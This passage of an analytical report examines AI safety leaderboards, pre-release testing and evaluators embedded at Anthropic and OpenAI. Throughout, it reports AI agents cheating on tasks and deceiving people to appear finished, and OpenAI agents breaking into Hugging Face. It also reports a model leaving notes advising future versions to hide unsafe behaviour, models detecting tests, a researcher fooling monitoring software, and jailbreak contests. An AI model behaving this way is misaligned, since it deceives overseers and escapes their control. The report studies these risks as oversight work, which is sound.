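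The slowest-changing group of indicators is the best argument for ratings that come out once or twice a year. A company rarely changes its legal structure, and a policy that protects employees who report problems may stay in force for years. But some of these indicators stay the same only because they record a past action. Stelling and colleagues list six companies, including Mistral and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai), that promised at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit to publish a safety framework but still had not done so. Their signatures remain on the record, but each year those signatures are weaker evidence of whether the companies are keeping the promise.

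## Can model leaderboards and release-time tests keep pace with new models?

Test results for a particular model can be out of date within weeks. Leaderboards can update their results soon after each release, and pre-release tests are designed to be current when a model comes out. But leaderboards keep up only by testing a narrow set of behaviors, and the few teams that do pre-release testing cannot cover every model.

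### How a leaderboard adds a model

The researchers who run a leaderboard do most of their work before a new model exists. They write a fixed set of requests or tasks, decide how to score the results, and automate as much of the process as they can. When a model comes out, they test it through the service that ordinary customers use and add its score to the table. They don't need a contract with the developer, so the developer can't set their deadline or edit their results.

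By December 2, 2026, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a collection of leaderboards from the AI security company Gray Swan, had results for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, in reports dated November 17 and 18. If the models were released on those dates, the results took about two weeks at most, compared with a publication lag of 34 days for the latest AI Safety Index.

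But the results for a new model are often incomplete. Gray Swan had 16 results for GPT-6.2 Astra, but only nine for GPT-6.2 Sol and eight for Gemini 4 Neon. Its tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse each covered 54 models, while its test of cheating by AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) covered 20. A model may look good only because it has not yet been run on the test where it would do worst.

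Fixed questions are also easier to prepare for. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so they stay out of training data, which means outsiders cannot repeat the tests or judge whether the questions are fair.

Attackers also keep finding new ways around safeguards, so a model that resists last year's tricks may fail against this year's. Gray Swan collects new attacks through public contests, which it relaunched in October with $300,000 in prizes (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A contest from November 16 to 27 drew 5.7 million attempts by 4,508 people to break 26 models, and 2.8% of the attempts succeeded. Adding the new attacks keeps a test current, but older models' scores then look too good unless someone retests those models.

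### What the scores measure

On July 29, 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI security, launched its AI Security Leaderboard, which compares the safeguards of leading models. FAR.AI reported a hundredfold difference between them in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026).

A ratio like this is hard to interpret without the underlying rates. Attack success rates of 0.01% and 1% produce the same ratio as rates of 0.9% and 90%, but the danger is very different. The ratio is also very sensitive to small changes in the safest model's result. If testers break that model twice in 10,000 attempts instead of once, the ratio halves, although the model is almost as safe as before.

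The November contest also showed a large gap between models. Gray Swan reports that 0.3% of attempts succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest model to break, and 11.4% against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the easiest, a 38-fold difference. The contest took place four months later with its own selection of models, so it cannot confirm FAR.AI's figure, but it supports the view that safeguards vary widely.

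A low success rate per attempt may not stop a persistent attacker. In Gray Swan's test of safeguards against chemical misuse, 1.4% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker who tried 50 times would have a 51% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once and a 95% chance of getting past Neon's. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from their failures and developers can close suspicious accounts, but a fourfold difference per attempt can shrink considerably over a long attack.

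Artificial Analysis launched its Safety Index on December 1, 2026. It combines versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with the firm's own AA-Safety-Adversarial. The index focuses on harms that nearly everyone condemns, in areas such as weapons of mass destruction, hacking, self-harm and child safety. It leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right response is a matter of judgment, and data privacy, where the right response depends on context.

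The score gives more weight to refusing harmful requests than to answering harmless ones because the harms are so serious. The weights can determine which model ranks higher, as the invented figures in this table show. The cautious model refuses 99% of harmful requests but answers only 70% of harmless ones, while the helpful model refuses 90% of harmful requests and answers 95% of harmless ones.

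| Weight on refusals | Cautious model | Helpful model | Model that refuses everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84.5 | 92.5 | 50 |
| 70% | 90.3 | 91.5 | 70 |
| 80% | 93.2 | 91.0 | 80 |

The cautious model ranks first when refusals count for more than about 74% of the score. Someone choosing a model for a hospital might want a different weight from someone choosing one for a children's app, so the two separate rates are more useful to both than the combined score.

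Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, where separate filters may block a request before the model answers. It runs open-weight models locally, without such filters. This is realistic for misuse, because an attacker can leave the filters out, but a business's product that adds good filters to the same model may be much safer than the score indicates. The ranking is therefore a better guide to what an attacker could do with each model than to the safety of the products that businesses build.

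Gray Swan's tracker covers more of what agents do. Besides misuse, it tests for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task), sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reported large differences in how models behave as agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

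The reward hacking score is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%. An average of 8% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or that it always cheats in two and never in the other 23. In the second case, a customer whose work resembles either of those two scenarios would face a much higher rate of cheating than 8%.

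A different set of tasks can produce much higher rates. The Center for AI Safety's cheating test, CheatBench, gave Gemini a 75% probability of cheating and Grok 78%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. The lowest was 11%, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The two tests may have used different versions of Gemini, but a gap this wide probably also reflects how strongly each set of tasks encourages cheating. Both tests can help compare models, but they don't measure how often a model cheats in general.

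### Who runs the leaderboards

Gray Swan has the closest documented ties to developers. Forbes' *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and ByteDance as clients. The company sells Shade, an AI agent that attacks a client's system to find weaknesses, and Cygnal, software that blocks harmful prompts and responses. Gray Swan (2026) said $40 million of new investment, led by the venture capital firms Wing and Madrona, would help it deepen its partnerships with AI developers.

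Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. He chairs the board's Safety and Security Committee, which has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом*. Gray Swan sells to OpenAI and publishes safety scores for OpenAI's models. These ties probably explain why OpenAI did not name Gray Swan as one of the testers that have no financial or governance ties to it.

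OpenAI's models do well on the tracker. GPT-6.2 Astra beat Gemini 4 Neon on all three results that Gray Swan highlights for both models, and GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model to break in the November contest. OpenAI's safeguards may be better, so these results do not show bias. The contest results are fairly hard to manipulate, because thousands of outsiders made the attempts and did not know which model they were attacking. Google DeepMind is a client too, and Gray Swan still published unflattering results for its models. But outsiders cannot check the results of the private tests in the same way.

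Gray Swan also has a commercial reason to publish alarming results, because it sells protection against the weaknesses it finds. On December 2, it added prompt injection results for a version of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL labeled "Gray Swan Cygnet", apparently one with the company's own protection. If so, Gray Swan runs a test in which its own product competes. The same update added a credit to Meta on the reward hacking test, so a rated developer may have contributed to it.

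The tracker has an independence policy, as it should, but even a strict policy would leave Kolter with duties to both organizations. Whitehead's headline calls the tracker independent, which is true only in the sense that Gray Swan and the developers are separate companies.

Less is known about the other two leaderboards. FAR.AI has done testing for OpenAI, but it is not clear whether OpenAI paid for it. Artificial Analysis's main partners on its catalog of risks are NVIDIA and Microsoft, which both train their own models.

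| Leaderboard | Who pays | Board or leadership ties to developers | Other business with developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Leaderboard (FAR.AI) | Not established | Not established | Pre-release testing for OpenAI, payment not established |
| Safety Index (Artificial Analysis) | Not established | Not established | Risk catalog with NVIDIA and Microsoft, sales not established |
| Frontier Hazard Tracker (Gray Swan) | A company funded by investors and customers, including developers | Co-founder sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board and chairs its safety committee | Sells testing and protection to at least six developers |

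The leaderboards are also linked. Gray Swan is one of the 24 organizations that supported the risk catalog, which has five areas: cybersecurity, data protection, content, human-AI interaction and bias. Gray Swan sorts its general risks into almost the same five areas. If both leaderboards overlook a risk, these shared categories may be the reason.

### What a model's score leaves out

All three leaderboards rate models rather than companies, and they test models that outsiders can use. Some of the most serious risks, however, arise inside the company. For example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking part in a hacking evaluation. A ranking of how reliably public models refuse harmful requests would have given little warning of the break-in.

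Artificial Analysis introduces its index by citing recent incidents in which models pursued their goals persistently, often with harmful side effects. But its score measures refusals, and an agent that refuses every request for a weapon might still delete a customer's files to finish an ordinary task. Gray Swan's test of reward hacking is more relevant to this problem, but its 25 scenarios cover only a small part of what agents do at work.

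Test results may not carry over even to similar situations. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to learn much beyond the specific settings tested. Anka Reuel, who researches AI evaluation at Stanford University, said that testing a whole system, or several agents together, adds more sources of variation than testing a model alone. Leaderboards therefore have to choose between simple refusal tests, which are easier to repeat, and tests of agents, which are closer to real work but produce noisier results.

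### Too few testers for every release

Pre-release testers can examine some things that leaderboards miss, such as what a model can do with its safeguards switched off. But each test takes up the time of skilled testers, and there are too few of them.

OpenAI cited METR's limited capacity and a longer pilot as reasons METR had not evaluated GPT-5.5 directly. The pilot may have been a better use of METR's time than another short test, but GPT-5.5 came out without a direct evaluation by one of the few testers that take no fees from developers. OpenAI did have other outside testers for GPT-5.5. SecureBio tested Astra in only four business days. Even when a model has had outside testing, then, a well-known tester may have examined it only briefly or not at all.

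The number of releases makes the shortage worse. Gray Swan's five newest reports, dated November 10 to 18, cover two models from OpenAI and three from Google DeepMind. One team that spent the 20 business days AEF-1 suggests on each model would need 100 business days, or about five months. Closely related models may not all need a full evaluation, but someone would have to check how much they differ.

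A single round of testing may not be enough. Patricia Paskov, director of standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, described to NPR a cycle in which developers test a model, fix what they find and test it again before deciding on a release. Outside testers would need more time to take part in every round, but if they joined only the first, they could not tell whether the fixes worked.

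### When models outgrow a test

Even a new test reveals little about a model that can complete nearly every task. For example, to measure a model's time horizon, METR gives it tasks that take skilled people anywhere from minutes to many hours, then estimates the task length at which it would succeed half the time. This works best when the model fails a fair number of the longer tasks. If it completes nearly all of them, the 50% point is longer than the test's longest tasks, and METR has to extrapolate.

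If the longest tasks take people eight hours and the model completes nine out of ten of them, its odds of success on those tasks are nine to one. To estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 50% of the time, METR would have to assume how quickly those odds fall as tasks get longer. The table shows the estimates under two such assumptions, both for this model and for one that completes eight out of ten.

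| Success on eight-hour tasks | Odds halve when task length doubles | Odds fall to a quarter when task length doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 9 out of 10 | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| 8 out of 10 | 32 hours | 16 hours |

In June 2026, METR warned that its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. A single extra failure cuts the first estimate by more than half, and a different assumption cuts it by two thirds. Readers therefore could not rely on the evaluation's best-known number, even though the evaluation was current.

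Cheating can distort a model's test results. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the UK AI Security Institute tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on hacking tasks, and all five tried to get around the rules. GPT-5.4 did so at a rate of 14.1%. Counting such runs as successes may overstate a model's ability, while counting them as failures may understate it, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly.

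Models may also notice that they are being tested. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety*, a page of news summaries, OpenAI said in December 2026 that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers. This especially affects tests of behavior, including those on leaderboards, because a model may act more carefully in a test than it would with a real customer. Adding more models to a leaderboard or updating it daily would not help.

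A test of dangerous abilities can still serve as a warning once models are able to pass it. The same page reports that OpenAI's models had solved what was described as the hardest UK cybersecurity test. Such a result is good evidence that a model has reached a certain level of skill, but the test can no longer show how far the model exceeds that level or whether the next model is more dangerous.

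A test stays useful longer if its tasks are very hard at the start. The Center for AI Safety's Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete real freelance jobs to an acceptable standard. IT Brew reports that the best agent completed 2.5% of the jobs a year earlier, when the test could barely distinguish one model from another. The best models now complete about a fifth, which leaves plenty of room to measure further progress.

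Hard tasks take a lot of work to prepare. To extend its time-horizon test, METR needs longer tasks and a reliable estimate of how long people take to complete them. If three experts each completed ten 40-hour tasks, they would work a combined 1,200 hours before a model attempted any of them, and developers could release several new models in the meantime.

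## What do evaluators placed inside the companies change?

Pre-release tests and leaderboards cover models that are nearly finished. Some dangerous behavior appears earlier, while the developer is still training the model or when only its own staff can use it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports one example, which OpenAI published itself: during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users.

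Tests of the finished product can miss almost all such behavior. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI found that their tendency to compromise other systems fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran in the public ChatGPT setup, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. If an agent attacked another system in one of every 100 internal runs, a tester of the public product would need more than 10,000 runs to expect a single attack.

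Embedded evaluators can study training records, test unreleased models and question the people who built them. The idea went from proposal to practice within weeks. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in such evaluators, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

### Reviews before the evaluators moved in

By then METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports for almost a year. In the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) could interview staff and see non-public evidence as well as Anthropic's published test results. Anthropic later gave METR (2026) the unredacted text of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its opinion on March 12, which was 29 days after the date of the version it had reviewed.

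The review of May 8 was the harshest. In a report dated February, Anthropic had assessed the risk that AI would automate AI research, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. METR also criticized Anthropic for overlooking a way in which AI could substantially speed up research. An unpaid reviewer with confidential access was evidently able to publish a negative verdict, but it did so more than two months after the report.

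In these reviews METR mostly responded to arguments that Anthropic had written, but it set its own questions for the Frontier Risk Report, which it published on May 19. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how they used those models. METR asked whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission.

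METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes tests of what agents could do, using six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including an attempt to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check, but they were much weaker at strategy and stealth. METR also collected incidents from system cards, its own tests and private reports from the companies to find out whether agents would try to cause harm. Agents with hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their instructions to finish, or to appear to have finished. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power.

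METR also tested whether safeguards would stop an agent that tried to misbehave. One of its researchers spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as such an agent, and could disable or fool the monitoring software with modest effort. But an AI model has to do its hard thinking in writing, and METR judged that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been reading the researcher's notes.

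METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from an active investigation or keep it going if the company made a serious effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Less than two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in was the kind of overreach on a hard task that METR had described, though it did not quite fit METR's definition of a rogue deployment because OpenAI had started the agents itself for an evaluation.

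In the same *Progress Report*, METR argues that periodic assessments of a whole company are much more promising for risks of this kind than assessments of one model at its release. The argument is sound, because agents can misbehave inside a company at any time, though METR was writing for its donors and naturally wanted to present the project well. However, the Frontier Risk Report covers February and March, so its newest evidence was about seven weeks old when it came out, while that of the latest AI Safety Index was less than five weeks old.

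### Six METR employees at Anthropic

On October 15, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague who works on alignment risk, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend.

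Evaluators still cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. The first two have little to do with most safety questions, but the third could matter a great deal. METR's finding that monitoring was likely to work rested partly on architecture information, which showed that the companies' best models could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. Evaluators would need to know if Anthropic changed its architecture so that a model could do this.

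Anthropic withholds architecture details from the embedded evaluators because they may also work for other companies and could leak them, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic therefore decides whether the evaluators see some of the evidence they may need most.

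METR has more freedom over what it publishes. Anthropic cannot veto its findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted information. OpenAI had much broader rights over METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

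These terms came out of hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier the same week that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open. The day before the announcement, METR had published a proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about any redactions or limits on access. Public attention may have helped METR get better terms, but a lesser-known evaluator could not count on it.

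Anthropic's other evaluators do have weaker rights. The company is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions the evaluator can dispute | None named |
| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

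SecureBio is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, which are among the most serious risks. It needs Anthropic's permission to make its findings public. Anthropic says it will consider expanding SecureBio's rights after the review.

The six METR employees work under enforceable agreements and separately from their colleagues. Infobae reports that even METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the six employees' work. This arrangement protects Anthropic's secrets, but it also prevents the rest of METR from checking the raw evidence and correcting mistakes.

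### Accenture and the evaluators' open letter

Accenture, a large consulting firm, was the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named. Its specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended. Meta has also used Faculty for biosecurity work.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies also run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A harsh report could therefore put more than Accenture's evaluation fee at risk.

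A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture's joint group with Anthropic appears to be the kind of business they meant. The signatories could benefit from such a rule, since excluding large consulting firms would leave more of the work to specialist evaluators. But the rule would also protect the public, which is why other professions restrict what auditors may sell to their clients.

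Anthropic said it paid because the work was important and urgent. It acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it (CNBC). These reasons explain the fee, but they don't explain why the evaluator should be a business partner.

The arrangement is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own requirements, which are expertise, sufficient access, freedom to publish, and independence. Anthropic describes independence as having no stake in the developer and no financial or operational dependence on it. Accenture as a whole might meet that standard, since one client may account for only a small part of its income. But the people who run the joint business group depend on Anthropic much more, and it would help to know whether they have any say over Faculty's work.

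### OpenAI's pilot and its four assessors

OpenAI tested embedding outside evaluators before it promised to do so. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each placed one researcher in the company to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. But OpenAI's staff accompanied them on site, and their OpenAI computers stayed in the building, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

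On November 16, OpenAI announced a larger first phase with four organizations. Their tasks differ:

- Apollo Research is assessing whether models could secretly work against their developer and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. A second test of the monitoring system is planned.
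- Transluce, a nonprofit research group, is looking for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after the main training.
- Goodfire, which studies the calculations inside AI models, is helping to monitor and debug training runs.

OpenAI says that, depending on the task, the assessors get some of the resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and intermediate versions of models (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work with outside assessors, called this "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

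Apollo has the most detailed published terms. A team of six will spend four months testing four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. The assessment covers much of what a pre-release tester never sees, but it is limited to those claims and to particular models and periods. Apollo would not normally look into problems outside that scope.

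OpenAI also selects the employees who may talk to Apollo, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. The team cannot publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

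OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions. This improves on the summer pilot, in which METR and Redwood could not disclose OpenAI's redactions on their own. Still, almost any damaging evidence from inside a developer will also be confidential, so it is hard to enforce a rule against redacting findings because they are unfavorable.

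Goodfire's role is closer to that of a contractor. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use its findings to improve their models, though it will also publish some of what it learns. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire is not desperate to please OpenAI, but it is still awkward for Goodfire to independently assess a company that might buy it.

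| | METR at Anthropic | Accenture at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Not established | Six people |
| Duration | Not established | Not established | Four months |
| Who pays | METR's donors | Anthropic | Not established |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and company practices | Model behavior and safeguards | Four claims about subversion |
| Contact with staff | Like a colleague's, apart from the excluded categories | Not established | Only employees OpenAI has approved, unless OpenAI is involved |
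| Right to publish | No veto, redactions in narrow categories | More limited than METR's | Two reports, subject to redaction of confidential information |

### Does this amount to employee-like access?

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, considers the four assessors good choices and welcomes the program because nobody forced OpenAI to start it. But he argues that it clearly falls short of Altman's promise. He adds that OpenAI's announcement linked the program to its commitments under the White House accord, a voluntary agreement from September, and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge.

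Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, criticized the assessors' limited access in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). By her reading, only two of the four assessors may talk to employees, and none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She said evaluators need those conversations because employees "tell you what you're missing".

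OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and can request official statements about things they have heard informally. Both replies are reasonable for a first phase, but assessors still have to request conversations that employees can have with their colleagues without asking.

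These limits make the first phase better suited to questions about models than to questions about the company. Apollo can use mostly records and experiments to check whether a training run rewarded subversion, and casual conversation would add little. But evidence of whether managers ignored warnings before a release is likely to be in messages and in the memories of people whom OpenAI would have little reason to put forward.

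### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and a third safety employee in early October, while it was still negotiating with the assessors. OpenAI says the employees broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni and Korbak say they were fired over how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the two organizations that investigated the Hugging Face break-in.

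OpenAI said it was committed to embedding outside assessors and was finalizing contracts with them. It announced the first phase about six weeks later. All three former employees have since said they worry that OpenAI is retreating from its promise. Korbak called Altman's words an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly.

Both sides could be describing the same events. An employee may see telling an evaluator more than the rules allow as part of the job, while the company sees it as a breach of confidentiality. To judge whether OpenAI acted fairly, an outsider would need to know what the employees shared, with whom, and how the company treats similar breaches that don't involve evaluators.

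The dismissals can affect assessments even if OpenAI was within its rights. Balesni wrote that former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. An employee who is not on the approved list cannot warn Apollo without OpenAI hearing about it, and after October few are likely to try. Clear written rules on what staff may tell an embedded evaluator would protect employees and the company's secrets. Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to this, because it lists what staff may not share and allows the rest.

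### What evaluators with inside access have found

METR and Redwood found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring system during the summer pilot. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary on October 22. By then the pilot had been over for 72 days. The findings described the system as it was on or before July 21, 93 days before the summary, and OpenAI had been expanding the system throughout. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood have not checked the fixes.

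The pilot was clearly useful to OpenAI, which could fix faults its own staff had missed. It was much less useful to the public, who learned three months late that an old version of the system had flaws.

METR was much quicker with its report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which it worked on from August 12 to October 29 and published on November 5. It had data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models and interviews with staff. The report shows what deep access can produce, although Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that this work began before the embedded evaluators' program and is separate from it (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)).

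METR estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but is very uncertain about that share. It is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause (Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026)).

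Anthropic had reported a lower figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, so nobody outside the company could have calculated it. The three newest models finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* An assessor who waited for each model's release would have seen the acceleration later.

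Working inside Anthropic also helped METR discount misleading evidence. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because employees had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. Overall, the evidence did convince METR that there was a substantial acceleration, which its team had not expected, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

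Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. In *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of the report, METR admits that the public must rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal. METR's own team disagreed about how to interpret the hidden evidence, which had several plausible readings.

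McCandlish accepts that the redactions make the work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, which would increase the risk that worries METR. The argument is plausible for this subject, but it would apply to nearly any evidence about how a developer makes progress. METR's October agreement restricts redactions to narrow categories, so later reports may show more, depending on how Anthropic interprets those categories. Anthropic also regards details of its training and computing power as sensitive.

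Anthropic allowed the report's alarming conclusions about risk to appear, which is encouraging but not a hard test of METR's freedom. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may well like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before. A harder test would be a finding that Anthropic had hidden an incident or broken its own safety rules, which would only hurt the company.

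Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the report and Anthropic's safety framework, the company appeared to have crossed the framework's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish said Anthropic would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood against the framework. Without the report, only Anthropic would have had enough evidence to raise the matter.

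### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside the largest banks. A bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so examiners work on site to spot dangerous ones before they harm the public. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect.

Supervision seems to work for banks. *The Case For Strong, Effective Banking Supervision* (Barr, 2025), a speech by a governor of the US Federal Reserve, cites research that banks under more oversight are safer than their peers and just as profitable. They also tend to have steadier incomes and fewer loan losses. Barr helps run the system he is defending, and the research concerns close supervision in general. It supports regular inspection by people with power and access, but does not show that examiners do better when they are based inside the bank.

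Examiners also miss problems, and their access to a company's records is of little use if nobody acts in time. Many regulatory experts partly blame supervisory failures for the collapse of three US lenders in 2023, according to Reuters' *US regulators cancel bank exams as Trump rollback gathers pace* (2025).

Embedded evaluators are weakest at acting on the problems they find. Bank examiners can formally order a bank to fix a problem, whereas METR can only describe it and hope that Anthropic, its customers or the government will respond. In Gujarat, most of the effect that more honest audits had on pollution also depended on a regulator's penalties. However, bank supervision is confidential, so the public rarely learns what an examiner found, while METR has much more freedom to speak publicly.

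Anthropic and OpenAI invited their evaluators voluntarily and could decline to renew the arrangement, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. Apollo's assessment lasts only four months. An evaluator who hopes to stay has a reason to be tactful, even without a fee. Legal backing would not remove every such risk. In 2025, US regulators postponed, narrowed or canceled some bank examinations, partly because policy had changed and partly because they lacked staff. Some supervisors also began to set a narrower scope for examinations at the outset, much as OpenAI and Apollo have done by agreeing on four claims.

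The number of evaluators is another difference. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks have teams of examiners and procedures established over decades, while six researchers would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the same announcement the best news he had seen all week. Six people inside a company can find serious problems, even though they can't vouch for material they haven't had time to read, so the two views don't really conflict.

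METR could not easily place more evaluators inside companies. It has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so its six-person team at Anthropic already takes up more than 12% of them. Teams of the same size at Google, Meta and OpenAI would bring the total to 24, more than 48% of its staff.

Daily contact could also make the evaluators less critical. They share offices with Anthropic's staff, depend on them for explanations and may come to see problems the way the staff do. Nothing METR has published suggests that this has happened, but people seldom notice such a change in themselves.

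Bank examiners rotate, according to Krell. Rotation would be more disruptive for an AI evaluator, because the work takes so long to learn. METR spent 11 weeks on the November report and changed its view several times about whether Anthropic faced obstacles to further progress, each time after receiving more detailed information. If its team had left halfway through, it might have published the wrong answer.

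## What do laws and the White House accord require?

Anthropic and OpenAI accept outside scrutiny voluntarily, but a law could require it. Illinois is the only US state that requires independent audits of AI developers, and its requirement starts in 2028. California has adopted rules for AI auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. The European Union expects outside tests of individual models under a code that developers can choose not to sign.

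The table shows the position in December 2026.

| Rule | Who must be assessed | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Conflicts barred | When the assessment is renewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
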